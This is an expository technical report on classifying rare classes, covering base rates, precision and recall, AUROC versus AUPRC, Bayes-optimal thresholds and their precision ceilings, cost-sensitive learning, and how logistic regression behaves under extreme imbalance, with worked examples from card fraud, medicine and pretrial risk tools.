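# Imbalanced classification and the limits of supervised learning for finding rare instances

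## What does it mean for a classifier to find or miss a rare class?

Imbalanced classification is the task of sorting items into classes when one class is much smaller than the others. The small class is usually the one people want to find, such as fraud among honest payments or flawed welds in a factory. Errors in such settings are seldom equally serious. Weiss (2012) points out in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* that in medicine a false alarm may lead to another test and some worry, while a missed case of a treatable disease may end in death. Particle physics has an extreme case of imbalance. According to CERN's *How did we discover the Higgs boson?*, the laboratory's collider produces this particle in about one in a billion collisions.

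The class that people search for is the *rare class*, also called the positive or minority class. The *common class*, also called the negative or majority class, makes up nearly everything else. The share of all items that belong to the rare class is the *base rate*, written π. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives figures for card fraud. In 2024, payment firms reported about 17.06 million fraudulent payments out of 111.05 billion made with cards from the European Economic Area. That is a base rate of 0.015%, or one payment in 6,500, excluding any fraud that nobody noticed.

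There is no agreed threshold for how small a class must be before the data count as imbalanced. Weiss regards ten common items to one rare item as modest imbalance and anything beyond a thousand to one as extreme. These ratios do not show how many rare examples there are. A collection with 10,000 rare and 1,000,000 common items has the same ratio as one with 10 rare and 1,000 common items, but the second has only ten rare examples to learn from, and these may not include every form the rare class takes.

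### From measurements to labels

A classifier works from measurements of each item, called *features*. For a card payment, these might be the amount, the hour and the distance from the previous purchase. An item with 30 features is a point in a 30-dimensional *feature space*. The classifier is a function that gives every point in this space a number, the *score*. The score s usually lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that an item with those features is rare.

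To arrive at such a function, a training algorithm starts from examples whose class is known and adjusts the function until a measure of its errors, the *training loss*, is as small as the algorithm can make it. The standard choice, as Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, note, is log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

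Here n is the number of training items, and y is 1 for a rare item and 0 for a common one. A rare item with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a rare item with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily. Every item has the same weight. If the features carried no information, giving every item the score π would minimize the loss. For card fraud, π is 0.00015.

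A classifier that outputs scores needs a *threshold* to turn them into labels, and it labels as rare every item that scores above the threshold. The *decision region* of the rare class is the part of feature space where items get this label. It can consist of several separate pieces, and it can leave out parts of the space that the rare class occupies. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* gives an artificial example in which the rare class occupies five patches of the space, one large and four small. The learned classifier covers four of them, some crudely, and misses the fifth. When the imbalance is extreme, the decision region is often empty. This is sometimes a fault in the model, but in other cases labeling nothing as rare produces the fewest errors.

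Most software sets the threshold at 0.5. Provost, in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, traces this default to two assumptions: that the aim is to maximise accuracy, and that the classifier will meet the same mix of classes in use as in training. The default is sensible if both hold, but with imbalanced data at least one almost certainly fails, because a miss is worse than a false alarm or because the training data has a different mix of classes. Provost therefore warns that using standard classifiers without adjusting the threshold "may well be a critical mistake".

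### The arithmetic of a rare class

Suppose 100 items in a collection of a million are rare, so that π is 0.01%. A classifier that labels every item common finds none of the rare ones, but its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, is 99.99%. This is the *accuracy paradox*. Accuracy is an average over all items, so errors on 100 items in a million barely lower it.

Now take a detector that flags 90 of the 100 rare items. Its *recall*, the share of rare items that it finds, is 90%. Suppose its *false-positive rate*, the share of common items that it flags by mistake, is 1%. It then flags 9,999 of the 999,900 common items, so anyone who checks every flagged item has to open 10,089 items to find the 90 rare ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are rare, is 0.9%.

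| | Rare items found | False alarms | Total errors | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything common | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.99% | undefined |
| Detector | 90 | 9,999 | 10,009 | 99.00% | 0.9% |

The classifier that finds nothing has clearly higher accuracy than the detector. To match that accuracy with the same recall, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 9,999 to 90, a false-positive rate of 0.009%.

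The general relation, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, follows from counting the two kinds of flagged item. With recall R and false-positive rate F,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

On a collection where half the items belong to the rare class, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%, but only because a smaller share of the items are common ones it could wrongly flag. On the European card payments of 2024, it would catch about 15 million frauds and flag 1.1 billion honest payments, a precision of 1.4%. When π is small, precision is approximately πR/F, so if the rare class becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same.

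Still, a precision of 0.9% may be useful. Someone checking items at random would go through 10,000 on average to find each rare one, while someone checking only flagged items would go through 112. Whether that is good enough depends on the time or money it takes to check an item and the harm done by missing a rare one, neither of which is included in precision.

Recall is unreliable when measured on a test set with few rare items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with 20 rare items among 120. They draw 20 random test sets of 18 items each, and the measured recall of the same kind of classifier ranges from 25% to 100%. The highest accuracy, 94.4%, comes from a test set with only one rare item. When they instead split the data into five parts with equal shares of rare items and test on each part in turn, recall stays between 50%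 and 65% over 20 repetitions.

### Labelling and ranking are two jobs

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate describe a classifier at one threshold, but many searches do not need a threshold. A fraud investigator with time for 500 cases a day needs the 500 most suspicious payments at the top of a list, whether the software labels 40 of them fraudulent or none. She needs *ranking*, which means putting items in order so that somebody can inspect the top, rather than *labelling*, which means deciding on a class for each item.

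A model can fail at labeling items and still succeed at ranking them. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves the items in the same order, so the investigator's list does not change. But no score now exceeds 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels every item common.

Two measures judge the order without fixing a threshold. The first is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. It equals the chance that a random rare item scores above a random common one, with ties counting one half, as the formula in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) makes explicit:

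$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

S⁺ is the score of the rare item and S⁻ is the score of the common one. A perfect order gives an AUROC of 1. A random order gives 0.5, as does a model that gives every item the same score. For the detector in the example, count a flag as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. The AUROC is then 0.945, which is excellent, although 99 in 100 of the detector's alarms are wrong. Both can be true because the AUROC formula does not include the base rate.

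It does enter the second measure, *AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall (some papers write AUCPR, and "average precision" is a common way to estimate it). A random order has an expected AUPRC equal to π, so a value means little until one sets it beside the base rate. The dependence comes in through precision, which falls as the rare class gets rarer even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two measures in a form that makes them easy to compare:

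$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\,[F(t)] \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{\Pr(s>t)}\right]$$

In both formulas, t is the score of a randomly chosen rare item, F(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and Pr(s>t) is the share of all items that score higher than t. AUROC averages the false-positive rate directly. AUPRC first divides it by the share of items above the threshold. That share is tiny near the top of the list, so a few common items there lower AUPRC a lot, while the same number further down barely lower it. Researchers disagree about which of the two to use when choosing between models.

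Two medical studies had similar AUROCs but very different average precision (AUPRC). Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, searched 66,951 heart recordings for the 142 that carry the pattern of a congenital conduction disorder, a base rate of 0.21%. On held-out recordings, the system reached an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595, close to 300 times what a random order would give. *Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance* reports an AUROC of 0.912 at a higher base rate of 0.5%, but an AUPRC of only about 0.05, some ten times the random level. Rarity cannot explain the gap, since the study with the rarer class has the higher average precision. The top of the Alzheimer's ranking must contain a much larger share of negatives than the top of Altman's. Altman's test set contained only 14 rare recordings,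 so the 0.595 is a rough estimate, but the difference is too large to put down to that alone. The stated purpose of Altman's system is also to rank recordings, and it reports each one's percentile within a fixed reference set rather than a probability.

Models that do the opposite, ranking passably but labelling almost nothing positive, are easy to find. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a neural network to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. It ranked the images better than chance for all 14 findings, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled no images positive for 11 of them. The clearest example is cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which had a base rate of 2.7%, an AUROC of 0.830, an AUPRC 6.8 times the random level, and a recall of zero. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute the problem to the threshold and the size of the scores, and recommend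 choosing a separate threshold for each finding. They trained the network only briefly on small, blurred images, so its results don't indicate how well good X-ray models perform, but they do show that a model's scores can rank images usefully even when none of them passes the threshold.

The accuracy paradox also appears in their Brier scores, where it is less familiar. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The network's score of 0.0453 is close to zero, but it is only slightly better than the 0.0472 scored by always guessing each finding's base rate.

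Hospital data show the same pattern. *Limited Predictability of Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage from Routine Pre-CT Clinical Variables* is about older people who may have bleeding in the skull after a fall. Models without correction for imbalance found none of the bleeds at a threshold of 0.5, although their AUROC reached 0.679. A lower threshold would have caught some. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a model predicting which of more than 17,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 would need dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928 but a recall of 0.372. A hospital that planned its dialysis capacity from those labels would miss nearly two thirds of the patients who needed it.

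Anyone who has a classifier's scores can turn them into labels by choosing a threshold, and can change the threshold when costs change. Scores cannot be recovered from labels alone, so 10,089 items flagged without scores come in no particular order.

### Three families of method

Methods for finding rare items differ mainly in which labels they need. A *supervised classifier* learns from items labelled as rare or common. An *anomaly detector* needs no rare labels. It models the common class, or unlabelled data that is nearly all common, and flags items that fit the model poorly. A *semi-supervised method* learns from a few labelled rare items and many unlabelled ones.

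The literature uses "semi-supervised" in two senses. *AnoOnly* (2023) uses it for training on a few labelled anomalies plus unlabelled data that are mostly normal. Other work uses it for training on normal data alone, and *Smart Anomaly Detection in Sensor Systems* (2020) presents both meanings. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the second usage "confusing terminology" and treats that setting as practically the same as the unsupervised one, since few people can be certain that their normal data are clean. This report uses "semi-supervised" only in the first sense and calls a method that trains on common items alone an anomaly detector. "Positive" can also mislead, because it nearly always means the rare class, but Ruff and colleagues label normal items +1 and anomalies −1.

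## When is ignoring a rare class the least-error answer?

In the example of 100 rare items in a million, the classifier that labels everything common makes 100 errors and the detector makes 10,009. A better classifier might make fewer than 100. The best possible one is the *Bayes classifier*, the rule that makes the fewest errors when we know exactly how each class is distributed over feature space. Its errors therefore don't come from small samples or poor models. Even this classifier sometimes gives the rare class no decision region, so it labels every item common.

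### The rule that makes the fewest errors

Let f₁(x) be the density of the rare class at a point x of feature space, that is, how thickly its items crowd around x, and let f₀(x) be the density of the common class there. Among all items near x, the rare ones are present in proportion to πf₁(x) and the common ones in proportion to (1−π)f₀(x). A classifier has to give them all the same label, because their features are the same. It will be wrong about one group or the other, and it makes fewer errors by siding with the larger group. So it should label x rare only if πf₁(x) is greater than (1−π)f₀(x), which rearranges to

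$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The *likelihood ratio* Λ(x) is how many times as probable the features x are in the rare class as in the common class. The right-hand side is the odds against a randomly drawn item being rare. These odds are 99 when π is 1%, 999 when π is 0.1%, and about 6,500 for the European card payments of 2024. Since the rule picks the class that is less likely to be wrong for every x, no classifier using the same features can have a lower error rate.

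If the likelihood ratio Λ is below (1−π)/π everywhere, the least-error rule labels every item common. For example, rare items may be fifty times more likely than common ones to have certain features, but if there are 99 common items for every rare one, most items with those features are still common.

### Two pairs of curves

Whether ignoring the rare class gives the fewest errors depends on how large the likelihood ratio Λ can get, which depends on the tails of the two distributions. For example, a single feature x might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and a mean of 0 for common items and 2 for rare ones. Then Λ is e^(2x−2), which grows without limit as x increases, so labelling items rare always reduces errors when x is high enough. With π at 1%, this happens above x = 3.30, where 2x − 2 equals the natural logarithm of 99. Only 9.7% of rare items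 lie above that point, along with 0.049% of common ones. In a million items, the classifier finds 972 of the 10,000 rare ones and raises 483 false alarms, a precision of 67%. It makes 9,511 errors, compared with 10,000 for labelling everything common.

| Base rate π | Odds to beat | Cut | Recall | Precision | Share of the all-common classifier's errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 68% |
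| 10% | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 74% | 30% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 63% | 0.3% |

The curves are the same in every row. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best possible classifier finds seven of every thousand rare items, and someone looking at its results on a test set of ordinary size would probably conclude that it had learned nothing.

Now replace the normal curves with double-exponential ones, which have a sharp peak and fatter tails. With unit scale, the density at x is ½e^(−|x−m|) for a curve centred on m. Keep the centres at 0 and 2. For any x above 2, the likelihood ratio is e^(−(x−2)) divided by e^(−x), which is e², or 7.39, however far out x lies. A reading of 30 is no better evidence than a reading of 3. Since Λ never exceeds 7.39, the region is empty as soon as common items outnumber rare ones by more than 7.39 to 1, which means a base rate below about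 12%. (A unit-scale double exponential has a standard deviation of 1.41, so these centres are closer together, in standard deviations, than the normal ones. Moving them two full standard deviations apart raises the ceiling to 16.9, still far below 99.)

Fat tails matter most when they belong to the common class. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) pair a normal rare class with a common class that follows a Cauchy curve, whose tails are much fatter still. At a base rate of 1%, the least-error classifier never predicts the rare class until the centres are about 8.7 rare-class standard deviations apart. Even at that distance, about 1.7% of the common items fall within two standard deviations of the rare centre, and these outnumber the whole rare class.

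### A ceiling on precision

The least-error rule labels an item rare only when its probability of being rare exceeds one half. If the region is empty, no point in feature space reaches one half, and so no set of flagged items can be mostly rare, whatever threshold produced it. More exactly, if Λ_max is the largest likelihood ratio anywhere,

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\pi\,\Lambda_{\max}}{\pi\,\Lambda_{\max} + (1-\pi)}$$

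For the double-exponential pair, precision can't exceed 45% when π is 10%, 6.9% when π is 1% and 0.7% when π is 0.1%. Flagging everything above 2 reaches this ceiling with a recall of 50%. Raising the threshold to 5 loses most of the rare items caught at 2 without improving precision.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) states the same constraint for a flag instead of a point, using the flag's recall divided by its false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, this ratio must be at least 33 for a quarter of the flagged items to be true positives, 99 for half and 891 for nine in ten. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot remove the limit, because it leaves the items in the same order.

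Pollanen's real-world example is the software that American courts use to assess defendants before trial. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before their case ends. At 3%, a "high risk" flag is right half the time only if it flags those defendants at 32 times the rate of the others. On data from Broward County, Florida, the tool COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Under the broad definition of violence used there, the base rate was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio gives a precision of 12%. Even at a base rate of 6%, which allows for the objection that the observed rate is too low because judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the flag would need a ratio of about 16.

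The ratio of 4.3 is for COMPAS at one cut-off. A stricter cut-off might have a higher ratio, but that would probably not help much. Another widely used tool has an AUROC of about 0.65 for violence. If its scores followed two normal curves, a cut-off strict enough for 50% precision at a 3% base rate would catch about one violent reoffender in a billion.

### The case against better algorithms

The best-known attempt to draw a general lesson from this arithmetic is Drummond and Holte's *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005), whose subtitle says that better algorithms "aren't the answer". The paper compares a classifier with a trivial one that always predicts the more frequent class, and measures the share of the trivial classifier's errors, or of its cost, that the classifier removes. If the trivial classifier is wrong 1% of the time, a classifier with a 0.4% error rate removes 60% of the errors,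 the same share as a classifier with a 20% error rate on balanced classes. Drummond and Holte therefore accept that a tiny error rate can be a substantial improvement over the trivial classifier, but they argue that such an improvement is usually not achievable.

They show this with *cost curves*, which plot error rate against the rare class's base rate, π. A classifier with a fixed miss rate M and false-positive rate F has an error rate of πM + (1−π)F, a straight line from F at π = 0 to M at π = 1. The trivial classifier, which always predicts the more common class, traces a triangle that is zero at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. Near π = 0, the triangle falls to zero while the line stays near F, so any classifier with a fixed threshold and some false alarms has a higher error rate than the trivial one once the rare class is rare enough. A Bayes classifier moves its threshold with the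 base rate, so its curve never rises above the triangle, but it can come very close.

Drummond and Holte drew the curves for three pairs of normal distributions, spaced so that the Bayes classifier removes 20%, 50% and 80% of the trivial classifier's errors when the classes are balanced. By a ratio of about 20 to 1, the curves for the two closer pairs are almost indistinguishable from the triangle. For the widest pair, the Bayes classifier is wrong only 10% of the time on balanced classes, but it removes only half of the trivial classifier's errors at about 10 to 1 and a quarter at about 50 to 1.

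With fatter tails, the advantage vanishes at a lower imbalance. For a double-exponential pair with a 20% error rate when balanced, they put that point at about 8 to 1. (The likelihood ratio for such a pair peaks at 6.25, so the exact figure is a little lower.) Two overlapping uniform distributions keep the same advantage at any imbalance. They have no tails, so part of the rare class lies where no common item falls, and there Λ is infinite. This advantage is fragile because it depends on that region containing no common items. In another of their examples, a feature takes three values, A, B and C. Half the rare items and no common items have value A, and the advantage again survives any imbalance. But if 60% of rare items and 10% of common ones have value A, the largest likelihood ratio is 6, and the advantage is gone at 6 to 1.

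Practical algorithms do worse than the Bayes classifier. Drummond and Holte's example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training item. With unlimited training data, the rule mislabels an item that has probability p of being rare with probability 2p(1−p), because either the item is rare and its neighbour common or the other way round. The trivial classifier, which calls every item common, is wrong with probability p, which is smaller whenever p is below one half. Where common items dominate, nearest neighbour makes almost twice as many errors as the trivial classifier. Two of the curves rise above the triangle at ratios as low as 10 to 1, and the best one does so beyond 100 to 1.

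These curves are all artificial, and there is much less evidence that real data are similar. Drummond and Holte ran the decision-tree program C4.5 on ten datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and looked for "pure" leaves, groups in which the tree finds only one class. On six of the ten, pure leaves held few of the items. On three more, the large pure or nearly pure leaves belonged only to the common class. Only the remaining dataset, a set of chess endgames, split almost entirely into pure leaves, and its error rate stayed very low however extreme the imbalance. In a companion paper, *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte show C4.5's cost curves for three such datasets. All three cross the triangle at some point, one of them close to the dataset's actual base rate.

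Drummond and Holte call the ten-dataset test informal and allow that some of the noise may come from the algorithm. An impure leaf shows only that this tree failed to separate the items. Their bound on the Bayes classifier is correct, but the performance of one 1990s program cannot establish the bound for a particular dataset. That bound also depends on the features. When measurements are independent within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three double-exponential features like the one above, each with a ceiling of 7.39, have a joint ceiling of 403. That is high enough for the least-error classifier to predict a 1% class in some region. Altman's search of heart recordings is a partial counterexample. Its average precision of 0.595 means that at some threshold more than half the flagged recordings were rare, so flagging them made fewer errors than flagging nothing. The test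 set was small, but the imbalance of 471 to 1 did not make the task hopeless.

Drummond and Holte assume that misclassification costs add up, so that three errors are three times as bad as one, and they exclude applications where this doesn't hold. Someone searching a library, for example, may need only a handful of relevant documents and not care about the rest. They also exclude a much-cited physics result that succeeded at an imbalance of a million to one, because it needed high precision on a small number of events and could ignore the vast majority of the others. They accept that a small gain over the trivial classifier sometimes decides between success and failure, though they think this is unusual. For anomaly detection, they keep the additive assumption because they think finding a tiny share of the anomalies is seldom worth much.

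They advise everyone else to change the task before changing the algorithm. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains. A car has eight wheels, and a warning that one of them will fail may be nearly as useful to the railway as a warning about a specific wheel. Failures are also less rare when counted by car. Earlier work on phone fraud had similarly classified days of phone use instead of single calls. Grouping records this way does not always help, because if one wheel in eight is failing, the readings from the other seven add noise. It should help most when the event leaves traces in many records, such as when a fraudster makes calls all day on somebody else's account.

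### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, every error has counted the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule for unequal costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that an item is rare, and suppose that correct labels cost nothing. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1−p)C_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

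$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \Lambda(x) > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The second form, which *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also presents, combines costs and rarity in one expression. When the costs are equal, the threshold is again one half. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and π is 1%, the cost ratio and the rarity cancel, and the classifier behaves as if the classes were balanced.

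As Elkan points out, it can therefore be right to act as if an item belongs to the less probable class. In one of his examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability is above 3.8%, even though nearly all the payments just above that threshold are honest.

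In the double-exponential case at a base rate of 1%, the optimal classifier starts predicting the rare class once a miss is weighted more than 13.4 times as heavily as a false alarm. Every point above 2 has the same likelihood ratio, so all of them switch to the rare class together. Recall jumps from zero to 50%, with 13.4 false alarms for every rare item found. Weighting misses more heavily can justify those false alarms but can't lower their number per rare item found, because the ceiling on precision doesn't depend on the weights.

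Drummond and Holte take a similar position. Their diagrams combine misclassification cost and class frequency on one axis, so offsetting an imbalance of 100 to 1 takes a cost ratio of similar size. They insist that this ratio reflect real costs in the application and not be chosen just to balance the classes. If the rare events do little harm, they recommend simply waiting for them to happen. If the events do serious harm, users must accept many false alarms, and the most one can do for an unhappy user is to show that accepting them lowers the total cost.

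### Why ranking survives

An investigator who works down a ranked list does not need any item's probability of being rare to exceed one half. That probability rises with the item's likelihood ratio, so sorting by either gives the same order, whatever the base rate or the costs. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* shows that sorting by the true probability gives at least as high a recall as sorting by any other score, at every false-positive rate.

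For the double-exponential pair, the AUROC is 0.86 at every base rate, including those at which the Bayes classifier labels nothing as rare. With π at 1%, the top 72,000 of a million items contain half of the 10,000 rare ones, or about one in 14, compared with one in 100 among all items. But items above 2 all have the same maximum likelihood ratio, so the top of the list has no higher a proportion of rare items than the rest of the 72,000. With the normal pair, the proportion keeps rising towards the top of the list. The first 10,000 items contain about 3,200 rare ones, whereas the least-error rule found 972.

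Fraiman and Fraiman fix the share of items that can be inspected and look for the classifier that finds the most rare items within that budget. The best classifier is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, set where the budget runs out, and it always flags some items. A budget therefore acts like an unstated cost ratio. In the normal example, inspecting the top 1% is the best choice for someone who considers a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm.

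One test of this idea used credit-card clients of a Taiwanese bank, sampled so that 2% defaulted on their payments. At its usual threshold, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, found fewer than one of the 200 defaulters expected among 10,000 clients. With the threshold set to flag 600 clients, it found about 60. So about one in ten flagged clients defaulted, which is five times the overall rate but well short of the one half at which flagging a client starts to reduce error. Flagging almost no one at the usual threshold may well have been close to the least-error answer for these features.

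### Imbalance, dimension and separation

With real data nobody knows the two densities, and the classifier has to estimate them. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, try to put this into the same formula. They describe a problem by three numbers: η, the ratio of common to rare items; Δ, the distance between the class centres in standard deviations; and κ, the number of training items divided by the number of features. For normal classes with the same spread, their expression for recall is

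$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{\kappa}}{2} - \frac{\ln\eta}{\Delta\sqrt{\kappa}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve lying below a given value. With Δ at 2, κ at 1 and η at 99, this gives 9.7%, the recall in the worked example. With half as many training items as features, it gives 0.6%. Imbalance enters only through its logarithm, divided by the separation, so wider separation offsets a great deal of it. At 99 to 1, classes four standard deviations apart have a recall of 80%.

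The formula is more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. When κ exceeds 1, it gives a higher recall than the Bayes classifier has, which is impossible for a rule that minimises errors with the classes exactly known. The paper also claims that every item gets the common label beyond a "catastrophic" ratio of e^(Δ²κ/2). But the formula gives a recall of 50% at that ratio, and the paper's own calculations beyond it average between 24% and 34%. With normal classes, the region is never quite empty, as the first worked case showed.

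Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué took a balanced set of genomic data and removed more and more of one class. Logistic regression and three similarly simple models began with a recall of 75% to 80%, which fell to near zero by 20 to 1. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because at 100 to 1 a training set of 400 items has only about four rare ones, and small samples cause errors of their own. But at that ratio, logistic regression found no rare items, while a random forest trained on the same data found a few. If the forest's correct finds outnumbered its false alarms, as the high precision of most models in the test suggests, then labelling everything common was not the least-error answer, and logistic regression missed a region where the data supported predicting the rare class.

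## How does the shape of a model limit the room a rare class can get?

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested a logistic regression and a random forest trained on the same examples. The two models differ in shape, meaning the set of decision regions each can draw. A model can leave a rare class without a region even where the class's likelihood ratio is high enough for the least-error rule to assign it one, because no setting of the model's parameters produces a region there.

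### One slope for every item

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an item's features and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta^{\top}x)}}$$

The *intercept* α is a single number, and the *slope* β holds one weight per feature. The logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1−s)), is α + βᵀx, so the boundary between the two decision regions is a point when there is one feature, a straight line when there are two, and a flat surface when there are more.

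This shape is exactly right for the two normal curves centred on 0 and 2. Their true log odds are 2x − 2 + ln(π/(1−π)), which is a logistic regression with slope 2. The base rate π affects only the intercept, and at a base rate of 1% the formula gives the earlier cut at 3.30.

The model has trouble when the rare class occupies several regions, because the same α and β apply to every item (*parameter sharing*). If a patch of rare items lies on the wrong side of the boundary, training can include it only by lowering the threshold everywhere or tilting the whole boundary. Either change catches a handful of rare items but adds false alarms among common items along the entire boundary, even far from the patch.

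### When common items grow without limit

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the number of rare items, n, fixed and let the number of common items, N, grow towards infinity. The intercept then falls towards minus infinity, roughly as −ln N, and every score goes to zero. The slope usually approaches a finite value that depends on the rare items only through their average.

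The reason is visible in the two conditions that hold where log loss is smallest:

$$\sum_{\text{rare}}(1-s_i)=\sum_{\text{common}}s_j \qquad\qquad \sum_{\text{rare}}(1-s_i)\,x_i=\sum_{\text{common}}s_j\,x_j$$

With balanced classes, a rare item that already scores 0.95 contributes only 0.05 to the sums on the left, so the fit responds mostly to the rare items it handles badly. When common items are overwhelming, no item scores high. Each 1−s is close to 1, so the left-hand sums become n and n times the rare average x̄, and where the individual rare items lie drops out. On the right, each small score is close to e^(α+βᵀx). Dividing the second condition by the first cancels the intercept and leaves

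$$\bar{x} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[\,g(x)\,x\,]}{\mathbb{E}_0[\,g(x)\,]} \qquad\text{with}\qquad g(x)=e^{\beta^{\top}x}$$

where E₀ stands for the average over the common class. The right-hand side is the average of the common class after giving more weight to the items that score higher. The limiting slope is the one that moves this weighted average onto the rare average. If the common class is normal with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ (the table of its features' variances and of how they vary together), the weighting shifts its mean by Σ₀β, so

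$$\beta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x}-\mu_0)$$

The rare class need not be normal or have the same spread, because nothing about its spread enters.

The limit exists only if the common class does not have very fat tails and has some items on every side of the rare class's average. Owen computed the slope for one common class that meets both conditions and for two that each fail one.

| Common items N | Normal common class, one rare item at 1 | Cauchy common class, one rare item at 1 | Common class uniform from 0 to 1, rare items at 0.5 and 2 |
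|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.0098 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.00095 | 5.82 |
| 100,000 | 1.0003 | 0.0000095 | 9.54 |

In the first column the slope settles at 1, matching the formula. With a Cauchy common class it shrinks to zero, because any other slope would give enormous scores to a few extreme common items. In the last column the rare average is 1.25, outside the range of the common class. No reweighting of the common items can produce that average, so the slope keeps growing.

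Real data can come close to the limit at moderate imbalance. Owen took 29,812 chemical compounds with six measurements each, of which 608, or 2%, were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 active compounds with one artificial compound at their average changed the intercept from −3.7 to −10.1. The slopes barely moved, and the weighted sums from the two fits had a correlation of 0.9999. So logistic regression had used almost nothing about the active compounds except their six averages. Runge (2017), in *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors and its fast Lasso*, found in simulations that with yes/no features, such as those in databases of suspected drug side effects, the limit is very close to the ordinary fit even when the classes are balanced. With such features, the limit does not depend on which features occur together in the rare class. If each of two symptoms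 occurs in half the rare patients, the limiting slopes are the same whether the symptoms always occur together or never do.

The limit is a worse guide when the classes lie far apart. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, calculated how much the fitted slope varies around it from sample to sample. For a normal common class with unit spread, the variance is e^(z²)(z²+1)/N, where z is the distance of the rare average from the common centre. To bring the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 540 common items at z = 1, 27,000 at z = 2 and 8 million at z = 3. (The paper itself puts the last figure at roughly 100 million, using a cruder approximation.)

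### A rare class on both sides

Suppose a common class has a standard normal distribution and a rare class forms two equal clusters, around −3 and +3. Both classes average 0, so the limiting slope of logistic regression is 0. Every item then gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold separates the rare items from the common ones, even though the rare items lie where common items are scarce.

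The loss is easy to calculate if each cluster is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier with the lowest error rate labels an item rare if it is more than 3.26 from zero in either direction. In a million items, it finds about 4,000 of the 10,000 rare ones and raises about 1,100 false alarms. Sorting by distance from zero gives an AUROC of 0.97.

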